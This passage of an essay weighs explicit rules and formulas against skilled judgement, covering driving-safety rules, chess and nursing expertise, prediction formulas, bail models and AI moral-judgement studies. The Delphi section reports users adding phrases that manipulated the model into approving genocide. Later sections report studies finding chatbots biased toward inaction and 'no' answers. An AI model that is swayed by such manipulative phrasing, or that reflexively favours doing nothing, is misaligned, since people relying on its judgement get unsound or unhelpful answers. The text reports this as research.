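In RSS, the largest of these judgements is how hard other drivers might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the car behind can't know this. Assuming too little braking invalidates the proof, because the car in front may brake harder than expected, while assuming too much makes the car behind leave enormous gaps and obstruct traffic. The researchers wanted regulators to set the figures, with different ones for ice, snow and wet roads. A person or system must then detect that the road is wet. On the exit ramp in the rain, with a grip of 0.4, a car can't brake at more than about 3.9 m/s² even in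 a straight line, so one that relied on 4 m/s² would lose its guarantee.

The lorry on that ramp is a harder problem for RSS. A skilled driver brakes gently because the lorry is close behind, but the first rule of RSS makes the lorry driver responsible for keeping a safe gap. This is for a technical reason: if a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front, and engineers would have to consider all the vehicles at once. Under the first rule, the car can calculate a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obey the strictest. The fifth rule takes some account of the lorry, because a car shouldn't avoid one accident by causing another. But the proof is manageable partly because the first rule leaves out the vehicle behind, which a good driver would consider.

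What counts as reasonable also depends on convention. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally *social*", since it depends on what a particular society accepts. Merging into a small gap may be expected in one city but alarm people in another. Once a society has drawn that line, the translation can be used to work out what follows from the rules.

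In a later paper, Douer and Meyer tried to calculate how reasonable a single past action was. Their score depends on the difference in expected utility between the action and the best one available:

reasonableness = exp(*U*(action) − *U*(best action))

The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. Suppose the dairy operator doubts an alert and goes to look in the container. His expected loss is about 737 shekels more than if he had flushed the container. His score is exp(−737), which is practically 0, if we measure utility in shekels, but exp(−0.737), or about 0.48, if we measure it in thousands of shekels. Somebody has to decide how serious a loss of 737 shekels is before the formula can give a useful answer. When Douer and colleagues described a similar case to the five employees, in which the alert proved correct, most of them thought the operator had been right to look.

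Some engineers deliberately leave tacit skill out of their models of responsibility. *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems* (Sommerville, Lock and Storer, 2012) uses diagrams to map responsibilities when several organisations have to work together. It defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state of affairs while respecting the norms of the organisation and of society. Each diagram shows the duties, their holders (people, organisations or computer systems), and the resources they need.

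One of their diagrams covers an accident at a coastal nuclear power station. The rescue coordination centre for the Clyde has to check that ships in the area are safe, using information from the police and a nuclear liaison officer. The diagram doesn't show how the centre should do this, because that is for the centre to decide. The analysts then ask everyone what information they need, where it comes from, and what would happen if it were late or wrong. The answers can reveal that two organisations understand a duty differently, or that one depends on information that nobody has agreed to send.

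Such a diagram describes role responsibility and relies on competent people to fill the roles. It can assign a duty to software, such as a system that dispatches ambulances, but this only records what people expect of the software. It doesn't show that the software has the judgement to meet that expectation when roads are flooded.

### Why a partial model can still be useful

The objection that these models leave the skill out is correct, but a model can be useful without containing all of a skill. RSS does not specify how a car chooses its route, its speed or when to overtake. A manufacturer can use a neural network for these choices and apply RSS as a separate check that overrides the network whenever the gap to another vehicle becomes unsafe. A short written rule can then limit a network whose skills nobody can write down.

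Other people can also check such a rule for mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the RSS rules for following another car in a form suited to a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The researchers used this program to prove that cars obeying the rules do not collide. They then converted the model into working code by a method that preserves the proof, and ran the code in a simulator with monitors that check whether the simulated cars behave as the model assumes. When a simulation of an unverified version ends in a crash, the researchers can trace the fault back to the rules.

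Even a simple definition benefits from this sort of scrutiny. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They write that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and suggest adding weights so that the person who dumped more gets a higher score. By their own definition, though, each person's degree is 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. The weights make no difference, since no other change is needed to make either act decisive. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, either load alone would break it, and the weights would give scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

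Explicit rules are also easier to enforce. After a crash, investigators with a record of both cars' speeds and positions could work out when the gap became unsafe and whether the car behind braked as the rule required. They would not need to know what the neural network was doing, or to judge whether the car had been driven carefully in some broader sense. If the record showed that the car in front had braked harder than the regulator's figure, the regulator could change the figure.

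A proof about a model applies to a real road only while the model's assumptions hold, and monitors can detect only violations of assumptions that somebody thought to write down. RSS is also limited as a standard of responsible conduct because a car could satisfy its rule about following distances by staying parked. The researchers wanted their rules to allow useful driving, but the rules do not require it. Deciding when to set off, when to let somebody in and when to give up on a blocked road takes a different kind of competence.

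## Studies of human experts

The Dreyfus brothers' claim that explicit models cannot capture skilled judgement is partly a claim about people, and psychologists have tested similar claims since the 1950s. The brothers collected reports from skilled people and ran a small experiment with a chess master. Their model of skill acquisition also shaped the best-known research on how nurses become experts.

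### Chess while adding numbers

Julio Kaplan was an international master in chess, the rank below grandmaster. Stuart Dreyfus describes how Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up, as fast as he could, numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master over a series of games. Dreyfus concluded that Kaplan must have been playing by intuition, since the sums fully occupied his analytical mind. Dreyfus compared him to a politician who can add numbers while recognising faces in a receiving line.

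The trouble is that we don't know how well Kaplan would have done without the sums. Chess ratings predict the share of points a player should win as

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the player's lead in rating points. If Kaplan was 100 points stronger, he should normally have won 64 per cent of the points. If he won only 55 per cent while adding, he still came out ahead, but he was playing about 65 points below his usual strength. The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, complain that the brothers gave too little detail to judge the result. It is unclear how far apart the two players were, whether Kaplan played differently without the numbers, and whether the odd setting put his opponent off.

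Robbins and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *Working Memory in Chess* (1996). Their players looked for the best move in tactical positions while doing a second task. A task that occupied their inner speech made little difference, but producing random letters, which takes constant attention, made their moves much worse. This effect was about the same for strong and weak players. If strong players had largely stopped relying on deliberate thought, the extra task should have hurt their play less.

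Gobet and Chassy think it unlikely that Kaplan won on his general feel for a position, even if ordinary play demands less calculation than tactical puzzles. They argue that nearly every game between masters has moments when precise calculation decides the result.

There is good evidence that experts see a lot very quickly. Gobet and Chassy report a test in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. They also cite a finding that results at about five seconds a move share 81 per cent of their variance with ratings from games at about three minutes a move. Players who are best at slow games are therefore usually best at fast ones too. Extra time could still be useful, because it might improve everyone's play by a similar amount.

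Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) answered a later version of this criticism by pointing out that the original claim was about experts "when things are proceeding normally". Gobet (2018) insisted that he had described the model fairly. Rousse and Dreyfus have since allowed that experts engage in "perspectival deliberation", which they distinguish from beginners' calculation. Their replies make the model more plausible but harder to test. Unless its defenders define "normal" in advance, they can set aside any case in which an expert stops to think. The replies also limit what we can learn from the model about responsibility, since people most often have to answer for their decisions when things have not gone normally.

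### Benner's nurses

Patricia Benner, a professor of nursing, carried out the largest body of research based on the model. *Using the Dreyfus Model of Skill Acquisition* (Benner, 2004) reviews three of her studies over 21 years. For the first, between 1978 and 1981, her team interviewed 21 pairs of nurses, each pairing a newly qualified nurse with the experienced nurse teaching her on the ward. The team also studied 51 other experienced nurses, 11 new graduates and 5 students. The Dreyfus brothers acted as consultants.

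Benner's later study with Christine Tanner and Catherine Chesla, *From beginner to expert* (1992), covered 105 nurses in the intensive care units of eight hospitals. The nurses met in groups to tell stories from their work, and the researchers observed some of them and interviewed them at length. Nurses at different levels noticed different things about their patients. They also differed in their sense of agency, which showed in how they took responsibility for what happened to a patient.

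This is probably the closest thing to field evidence that skill and a feeling of responsibility grow together. But it can't show whether the feeling produces the skill, as the Dreyfus model requires. Experienced nurses may feel more responsible because they have more authority, while a new nurse who has to ask before changing a drip has less to feel responsible for.

The evidence for the stages themselves is weaker. Gobet and Chassy (2008), in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, object that the 1990s research sorted nurses into stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, neither of which reliably tracks performance. A nurse may also be fluent in one part of her job and hesitant in another, so it is unclear whether a stage describes the nurse or a piece of her behaviour. Benner's team also used the Dreyfus model to interpret the interviews,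 so it is not surprising that they found its stages there.

Gobet and Chassy also point out that interviews are a strange method for studying expert knowledge if that knowledge can't be put into words. Several of the skills on Benner's list plainly involve words, such as explaining a patient's condition and giving the reasons for a procedure.

Cash (1995), in *Benner and expertise in nursing*, accused Benner of retreating into tradition and authority. Benner (1996), in *A response by P. Benner to K. Cash*, replied that she had set out to articulate the knowledge in nurses' everyday practice in order to raise new questions for nursing science. Interviews suit that purpose, but it assumes that nurses can, with help, put much of their knowledge into words.

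A study of nurses who cared for premature babies suggests that outsiders can make part of an expert's tacit skill explicit and use it to teach others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein retell it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The nurses could often detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took them through particular cases in detail and listed the signs they had been responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

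### Patterns in memory

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and one of Hubert Dreyfus's main opponents, agreed with him that experts see what to do quickly and without conscious reasoning, but disagreed about what made this possible. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each. On average, the master then put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had done better on the real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called *chunks*, not because he had a better memory than the others.

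On this theory, a player stores a great many chunks over years of practice, and some of them become linked to actions. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of a king may bring to mind a bishop sacrifice. The player worked this out slowly the first few times and now remembers it. The same mechanism would let a nurse see that a baby is ill.

The brothers replied that the many chunks in a chess position will suggest different moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses among those moves. They thought an expert stores the position as an "unanalyzable whole".

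Gobet and Simon later built CHREST, a program that learns chunks for itself. It moves a simulated eye around positions from masters' games and sorts what it sees through a branching series of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on a particular square. If a pattern differs from the one stored at the end of a branch, the program adds a new branch, which takes eight seconds of simulated time. Patterns that recur often develop into *templates*, which have a fixed core and some open slots. CHREST can fill a slot in a quarter of a second, so it can quickly take in a new position that resembles a known type. Its simulated eye rested on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters.

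CHREST's learning procedure is an explicit model, but the program acquires the patterns themselves from examples. It reproduces much of what experts remember and where they look. A related program, CHUMP, used patterns to choose moves. Each stored pattern counted toward the moves that had accompanied it in masters' games. This is one answer to the brothers' question about how a player settles on a move. But CHUMP couldn't look ahead, and it played badly. Gobet and Chassy take this as a sign that experts need both recognition and calculation.

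Recognition can do more than CHUMP suggested. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network on ten million games whose moves a conventional chess program had evaluated. The network scores the possible moves in a position without looking ahead, and it reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess against people on the website Lichess. The brothers were therefore right that someone could in principle play superbly without calculating at the board. But the network is itself a computation, and its training relied on a great deal of calculation by the conventional program.

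### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have also extensively studied whether much simpler models, which add a few numbers together, can match expert judgement outside games.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this research with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will offend again, and has his age, his record and a report from the prison. With the *clinical* method, an experienced person reads the file, perhaps talks it over with colleagues, and forms an opinion. With the *mechanical* method, somebody applies a fixed formula to the same facts. Meehl found about twenty comparisons, and the mechanical method did at least as well in nearly all of them.

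Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did clearly better in 64 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' amount of experience made no difference to this pattern.

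The formula's advantage of 10 per cent is modest, and experts did about as well in roughly half the studies. But the Dreyfus model predicts that people with long experience will do much better than people who apply rules, and these studies hardly ever found that.

This is compatible with the test in which medical experts beat the rule-based program Internist-I, because the tasks differed. Internist-I had to find the right diseases among hundreds of possibilities, while most of the studies in these reviews involved a single prediction, such as whether a patient would relapse, from facts that somebody had already chosen and recorded.

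### A formula made from the expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists, some still in training, who judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, to estimate how much weight that psychologist had given to each score. For most of the 29, the formula agreed with the correct diagnoses slightly better than the psychologist had.

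It seems odd that a copy could be better than the original. To see how it happens, imagine a ward nurse who rates how closely patients need watching. She scores each patient's breathing and pulse from 0 to 10, and her considered view is

concern = 2 × breathing + pulse

A nurse scores two patients on breathing and pulse, counting breathing double, to decide whom to treat first. Patient A has 5 for breathing and 4 for pulse, which makes 14. Patient B has 4 and 5, which makes 13, so A should come first. But the nurse is sometimes tired or has just dealt with an emergency, so her total for each patient comes out 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability. A therefore gets 16 or 12, and B gets 15 or 11. She puts B first in one of the four equally likely combinations (12 against 15), so she gets the order wrong a quarter of the time.

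A formula fitted to hundreds of her ratings will be close to 2 × breathing + pulse, because her random errors average out. It will reflect her view of what matters and put A first every time. It will also reproduce her consistent mistakes, so if she gives too little weight to breathing problems in older patients, the formula will too.

An expert can still beat the formula if she notices something that it leaves out. Suppose the weights she uses are the best possible. A standard result, called the lens model equation, then gives the correlation between her judgements and what actually happens as

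*r* = *mc* + *h*√(1 − *m*²)√(1 − *c*²)

Here *m* is the correlation between the formula and the outcomes, and *c* is the correlation between the formula and her judgements. The last term matters most for the Dreyfus argument. It contains *h*, the correlation between the part of her judgements that the formula can't explain and the part of the outcomes that it can't explain. The value of *h* will be high if she has real skill that the formula doesn't capture, and about zero if her departures from the formula are just inconsistency.

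With *m* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.8, her accuracy is about 0.40 + 0.52*h*, so she does better than her own formula only if *h* is above about 0.19.

*Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, combined results from 249 such tasks in 86 articles. On average, the formulas predicted more accurately than the people whose judgements they modelled, and the part of those judgements that the formulas did not capture added little accuracy. This counts against the idea that experts generally have a large store of accurate intuition that no simple formula can reproduce. It is weaker evidence about people like Benner's nurses, because many of the tasks took place in laboratories, where participants had nothing to notice beyond the facts the experimenters gave them.

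Robyn Dawes found that even the expert's weights were hardly needed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared judges and formulas on several tasks. Some formulas gave each fact a random weight in the right direction, and others gave every fact the same weight. The table shows the correlation with the actual outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
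|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Adding up the facts with equal weights worked better than copying the judge in every row. The people in these studies apparently had no special skill at weighing the facts against each other. Dawes thought their main contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. This partly supports the Dreyfus brothers, who held that the hard part of a skill is seeing what is relevant. But it supports less than they wanted, because once somebody has picked out the relevant facts, other people can use them without having the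 skill.

### Judges and bail

In their 1980 report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected generally to evidence of this kind, arguing that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. They cited research on bail decisions, in which judges applied the published guidelines in the laboratory but in court mostly followed the recommendations of lawyers and probation officers. The warning about laboratories is fair, but a judge who usually follows a recommendation is easy to model, so the example is weak evidence that formulas cannot capture judgement.

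*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of several hundred thousand real cases in New York City rather than a laboratory experiment. State law required judges deciding on pretrial release to consider only whether the defendant was likely to miss the court date. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

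Comparing the model with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with identical files. She releases 60 who seem steady, and 12 of them miss their court date. She jails the other 40 because of how they behave in the courtroom, and 24 of those would have missed theirs. A model trained only on the 60 released defendants would estimate the risk for anyone with this file at 20 per cent, when the true figure is 36 per cent. A model could therefore look better than the judge simply because it learned from cases she had already sorted.

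The researchers dealt with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since cases go to whichever judge is sitting. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. The researchers could have the model choose ten of the 90 to jail. Because the outcomes for all 90 are known, they could count how many of the remaining 80 missed their court date and compare that with the number who did so among the 80 released by strict judges. The model chose better than the strict judges did.

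The main results are larger but rest on more assumptions. The researchers estimated that their model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. These estimates come from a simulation and depend on a guess about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Real judges might also have ignored the model's advice or followed it selectively. The evidence is still strong, because the judges were experienced and were making real decisions. They could also see the defendants, which the model could not, but what they saw seems to have misled them more than it helped.

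### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for experts. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person will drop the prediction, even though no study of cinemagoers has included broken legs. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, which is also why the rules for the wet exit ramp were incomplete. This limits any formula, as well as any learned model that has no input for the decisive fact.

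Experts have difficulty recognising a true broken leg, an unusual fact that makes a formula's prediction wrong. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 cases out of 100. An expert reviews the predictions and reverses ten of them. One of the ten is a true broken leg, which the formula got wrong. The other nine only seem special, and the formula was right about seven of them. By reversing all ten, the expert corrects three errors and makes seven new ones, so accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. Reversals improve accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases the expert reverses.

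People seem to find too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview, although an interview is where one would expect to hear about an exception such as a broken leg. But that result concerns impressions in general, so it doesn't count against someone who overrides a formula rarely and only for facts as clear as a broken leg.

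### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who often choose a good course of action at once without comparing it with others. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is pattern recognition. They agreed that it deserves trust on two conditions. The situation must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the person must have had a long time to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

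The driver on the exit ramp meets both conditions, since a wet road behaves in a regular way and a driver who misjudges it finds out within seconds. Chess players also meet them, as did the nurses who cared for premature babies, who soon learned from a test whether a baby was infected. Bail judges do not meet both conditions, because they may not hear what happened to the people they released and can never learn whether someone they jailed would have turned up in court.

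Feedback can also give experts false confidence in their skill. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so the patients he examined often did develop typhoid. He and his colleagues took each case as confirmation of his skill.

Ethical intuition does poorly by this test because, as Hubert Dreyfus accepted, ethics has no external measure of success. A person who relies on it may be wise or may be like the typhoid doctor, and they can't tell which from long experience or sincere feeling.

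### Accuracy and ownership

In studies of prediction, a simple formula usually does as well as an expert or better when the relevant facts are few and known. These studies therefore don't support a general claim that explicit models can't match skilled judgement. Experts keep an advantage in finding the relevant facts, in noticing rare exceptions that are obvious once seen, and in some fast, regular domains where nobody has yet recorded what experts respond to. Learned models are now removing part of that advantage, as they have in chess.

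None of this settles who is responsible for a decision. In a bail case, the model might say that a defendant has a 50 per cent chance of missing the court date. To turn that into a decision, somebody has to compare the harm of jailing a person, *J*, with the harm of a missed court date, *F*. If those are the only harms that count, jail is justified when

*p* × *F* > *J*

where *p* is the probability of a missed date. If jailing someone is 0.4 times as bad as a missed date, this defendant goes to jail, and if it is 0.6 times as bad, he goes home. No record of past cases can supply that number. Whoever chooses it is answerable to the defendant for the choice, and can't pass the question on to the formula.

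Goldberg's formulas show the separation more clearly. Suppose a hospital fits one to a psychologist's judgements and goes on using it after she retires. The formula weights each test score as she did, but its diagnoses are more accurate than hers. If it then misdiagnoses a patient, she has nothing to apologise for, because she never saw the patient and may not know that the formula exists. The hospital has to answer for having used it. If she still worked there, she would owe the patient an explanation for overruling the formula on a hunch, or for following it after the patient had told her something it could not take into account.

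## Experiments on teaching AI systems judgement and ownership

Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of individual psychologists. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and several universities tried something similar with moral judgement by training a neural network, Delphi, on many people's opinions. Delphi is the best-known early attempt to teach moral judgement from examples rather than from written rules. Developers have since moved from predicting people's verdicts to shaping how a language model itself behaves, including what it does after a mistake.

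### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an AI model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them from educated white Americans who did small online tasks for pay. They took the idea of learning from such judgements from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting people's judgements about many particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

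The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons for starting from cases. The first is that principles conflict. For example, a rule against lying forbids a lie that protects someone's feelings, while a rule against hurting people favours it, and neither rule determines which takes priority. The second is that starting from cases gives researchers fewer chances to impose their own values. The first reason is close to the Dreyfus brothers' argument that rules cannot settle every case, although they doubted that examples would solve the problem.

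Delphi learned a lot about context. It condemned killing a bear, accepted killing one to save a child, and condemned killing one to please a child. On 1,000 new examples, crowdworkers accepted 92.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 60.2 per cent for the language model GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, because the test questions came from the same collection as its training examples. GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent when its instructions included some worked examples, so much of its gap with Delphi came from unfamiliarity with the task. A more impressive test used 259 new situations, which the researchers wrote by adding details to simple actions. The details moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's every time, but agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when the size of the shift also had to match.

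Anyone could try Delphi online, and people soon found ways to make it give bad judgements. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that Delphi condemned drunk driving but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "without apologizing" made it call standing still rude, and adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it call even genocide acceptable. This is probably because people seldom mention everyone's happiness when describing something terrible, so the phrase usually went with approval in the training examples. The imaginary network that slowed down for headlights instead of rain failed in the same way.

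*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested the AI system Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morals. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. It rejected every questionnaire item that endorsed harming one person for the greater good, but approved of diverting a runaway tram so that it would kill one worker instead of five. It also called 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

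Jiang and colleagues included conventions deliberately, because some psychologists think there is no clear line between moral and conventional norms. That doesn't justify the verdict on the ketchup, because people in an earlier study rated such breaches an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

Fraser and colleagues answer the objection that people's moral views are inconsistent too by quoting the philosopher Abby Jaques: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." The public sent Delphi more than four million questions, and a fault that we would forgive in one person is more serious when a system repeats it on that scale.

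Some of the inconsistency may come from combining many people's answers. Suppose three raters consider a lie:

| | Lies that hurt someone are wrong | This lie hurts someone | This lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. A network trained on majority verdicts can therefore learn from a set of answers that no careful person would give.

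Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to training networks such as Delphi to make ethical judgments. They argued that such a network at best reproduces what one group of people thought at one time, whereas ethics develops through argument and dissent. Delphi cannot take part in that argument, and nobody can hold it responsible for its verdicts. The objection is right about Delphi but weaker against systems that can give reasons and reply to objections.

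Rawls later added that principles of justice and people's judgements about cases should correct each other. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that does this to a limited extent. For example, it breaks "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill". A second program then searches for the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest logical constraints. This version did 3.7 per cent better on questions designed to mislead Delphi and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones. As with Mobileye's rules for cars, the explicit model worked best as a check on a learned one.

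Delphi provides evidence about only one part of responsible conduct. It judged one-line descriptions whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning, whereas the driver on the exit ramp has to notice the wet road and the lorry without being told about them.

### Advice that people rate highly

Later language models can discuss a dilemma at length. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The researchers had shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. The judges were people recruited online, business students at the University of Pennsylvania, and a panel of academics and clergy. On average, they found the advice from the two sources equally useful.

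Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethicist Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

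These studies measure what readers think of advice they will not have to act on. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral explanations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than people's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that result to GPT-4's writing style. The human explanations also came from undergraduates, who may have had little reason to polish them. The comparison with Appiah is fairer, since he writes well and GPT-4 was copying him, but it still has no independent measure of which advice was better.

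The ratings do show that a model can give reasons that people, including professional ethicists, find good. Giving reasons is part of what Kuflik meant by moral accountability. Hubert Dreyfus's wise old doctor couldn't explain his decisions. A language model may have the opposite problem and give a very good explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its verdict.

### Whether the verdict follows the reasons

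One way to test an AI system's judgement is to change the wording of a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should tell his sister that her husband is having an affair, and it says no. If he then asks whether he should keep it to himself and it says no again, the wording has decided at least one of the answers, however good the explanations are.

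Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in every model they tested for it except GPT-4o. Their first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In other moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over doing something. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no".

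Asking each question both ways separates the two biases. Suppose an unbiased adviser would recommend telling the sister 60 per cent of the time. A preference for doing nothing lowers that figure by 15 points, however the man words his question. A preference for "no" lowers it by another 20 points when "yes" means telling her, and raises it by 20 when "no" means telling her. The chatbot then recommends telling her 25 per cent of the time with the first wording and 65 per cent with the second. Averaging the two gives 45 per cent, which removes the effect of the preference for "no" but not that of the preference for doing nothing.

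PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If so, training meant to make models careful has partly taught them to sound careful. A responsible person sometimes has to act. For example, a nurse who always preferred not to intervene would be a bad nurse.

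Results like these are fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold up. This concern applies equally to favourable and unfavourable findings.

A test can also be too easy if somebody has already picked out what matters in each scenario, as in Delphi's one-line descriptions. For a 2026 conference, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Most of the papers tested whether a model agreed with people about carefully prepared scenarios of this kind.

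In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored six leading models, ordinary people and professional philosophers on whether they identified the morally relevant features of a situation, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a coherent verdict and noticed missing information. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

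This experiment is the closest to the Dreyfus brothers' argument, and its result is roughly what they would have predicted. A model could weigh considerations well once somebody had listed them, but was worse at finding them. Dawes had found almost the reverse in people, who were good at knowing what to look at but bad at combining that information.

This evidence may mean that moral skill, like chess, can be learned from examples, and that the models have learned it unevenly. Or the models may have learned how people write about moral questions, and do well whenever a problem resembles one that people have often written about. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the difficulty of telling these two explanations apart the "facsimile problem" in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They proposed testing models on cases that are unlikely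 to appear in the training data. Good cases would look like a familiar wrong without being one. For example, a woman might open her neighbour's letters every morning because the neighbour has gone blind and wants to hear them. A model that objected that this invaded the neighbour's privacy would be responding to the case's resemblance to snooping.

If AI systems had no skill at judgement, it would be hard to explain why Delphi's verdicts moved the right way in all 259 new situations. But it is also hard to explain why a change of labels would alter their verdicts if they were fully skilled. An uneven skill, weakest at noticing what matters, fits both results better. Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so later models may have become better at noticing what matters.

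### A constitution that prefers judgement to rules

Delphi's designers wanted to predict what people would say, whereas Anthropic wants to give its language model, Claude, a character. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document it uses in training that describes the values it hopes Claude will have.

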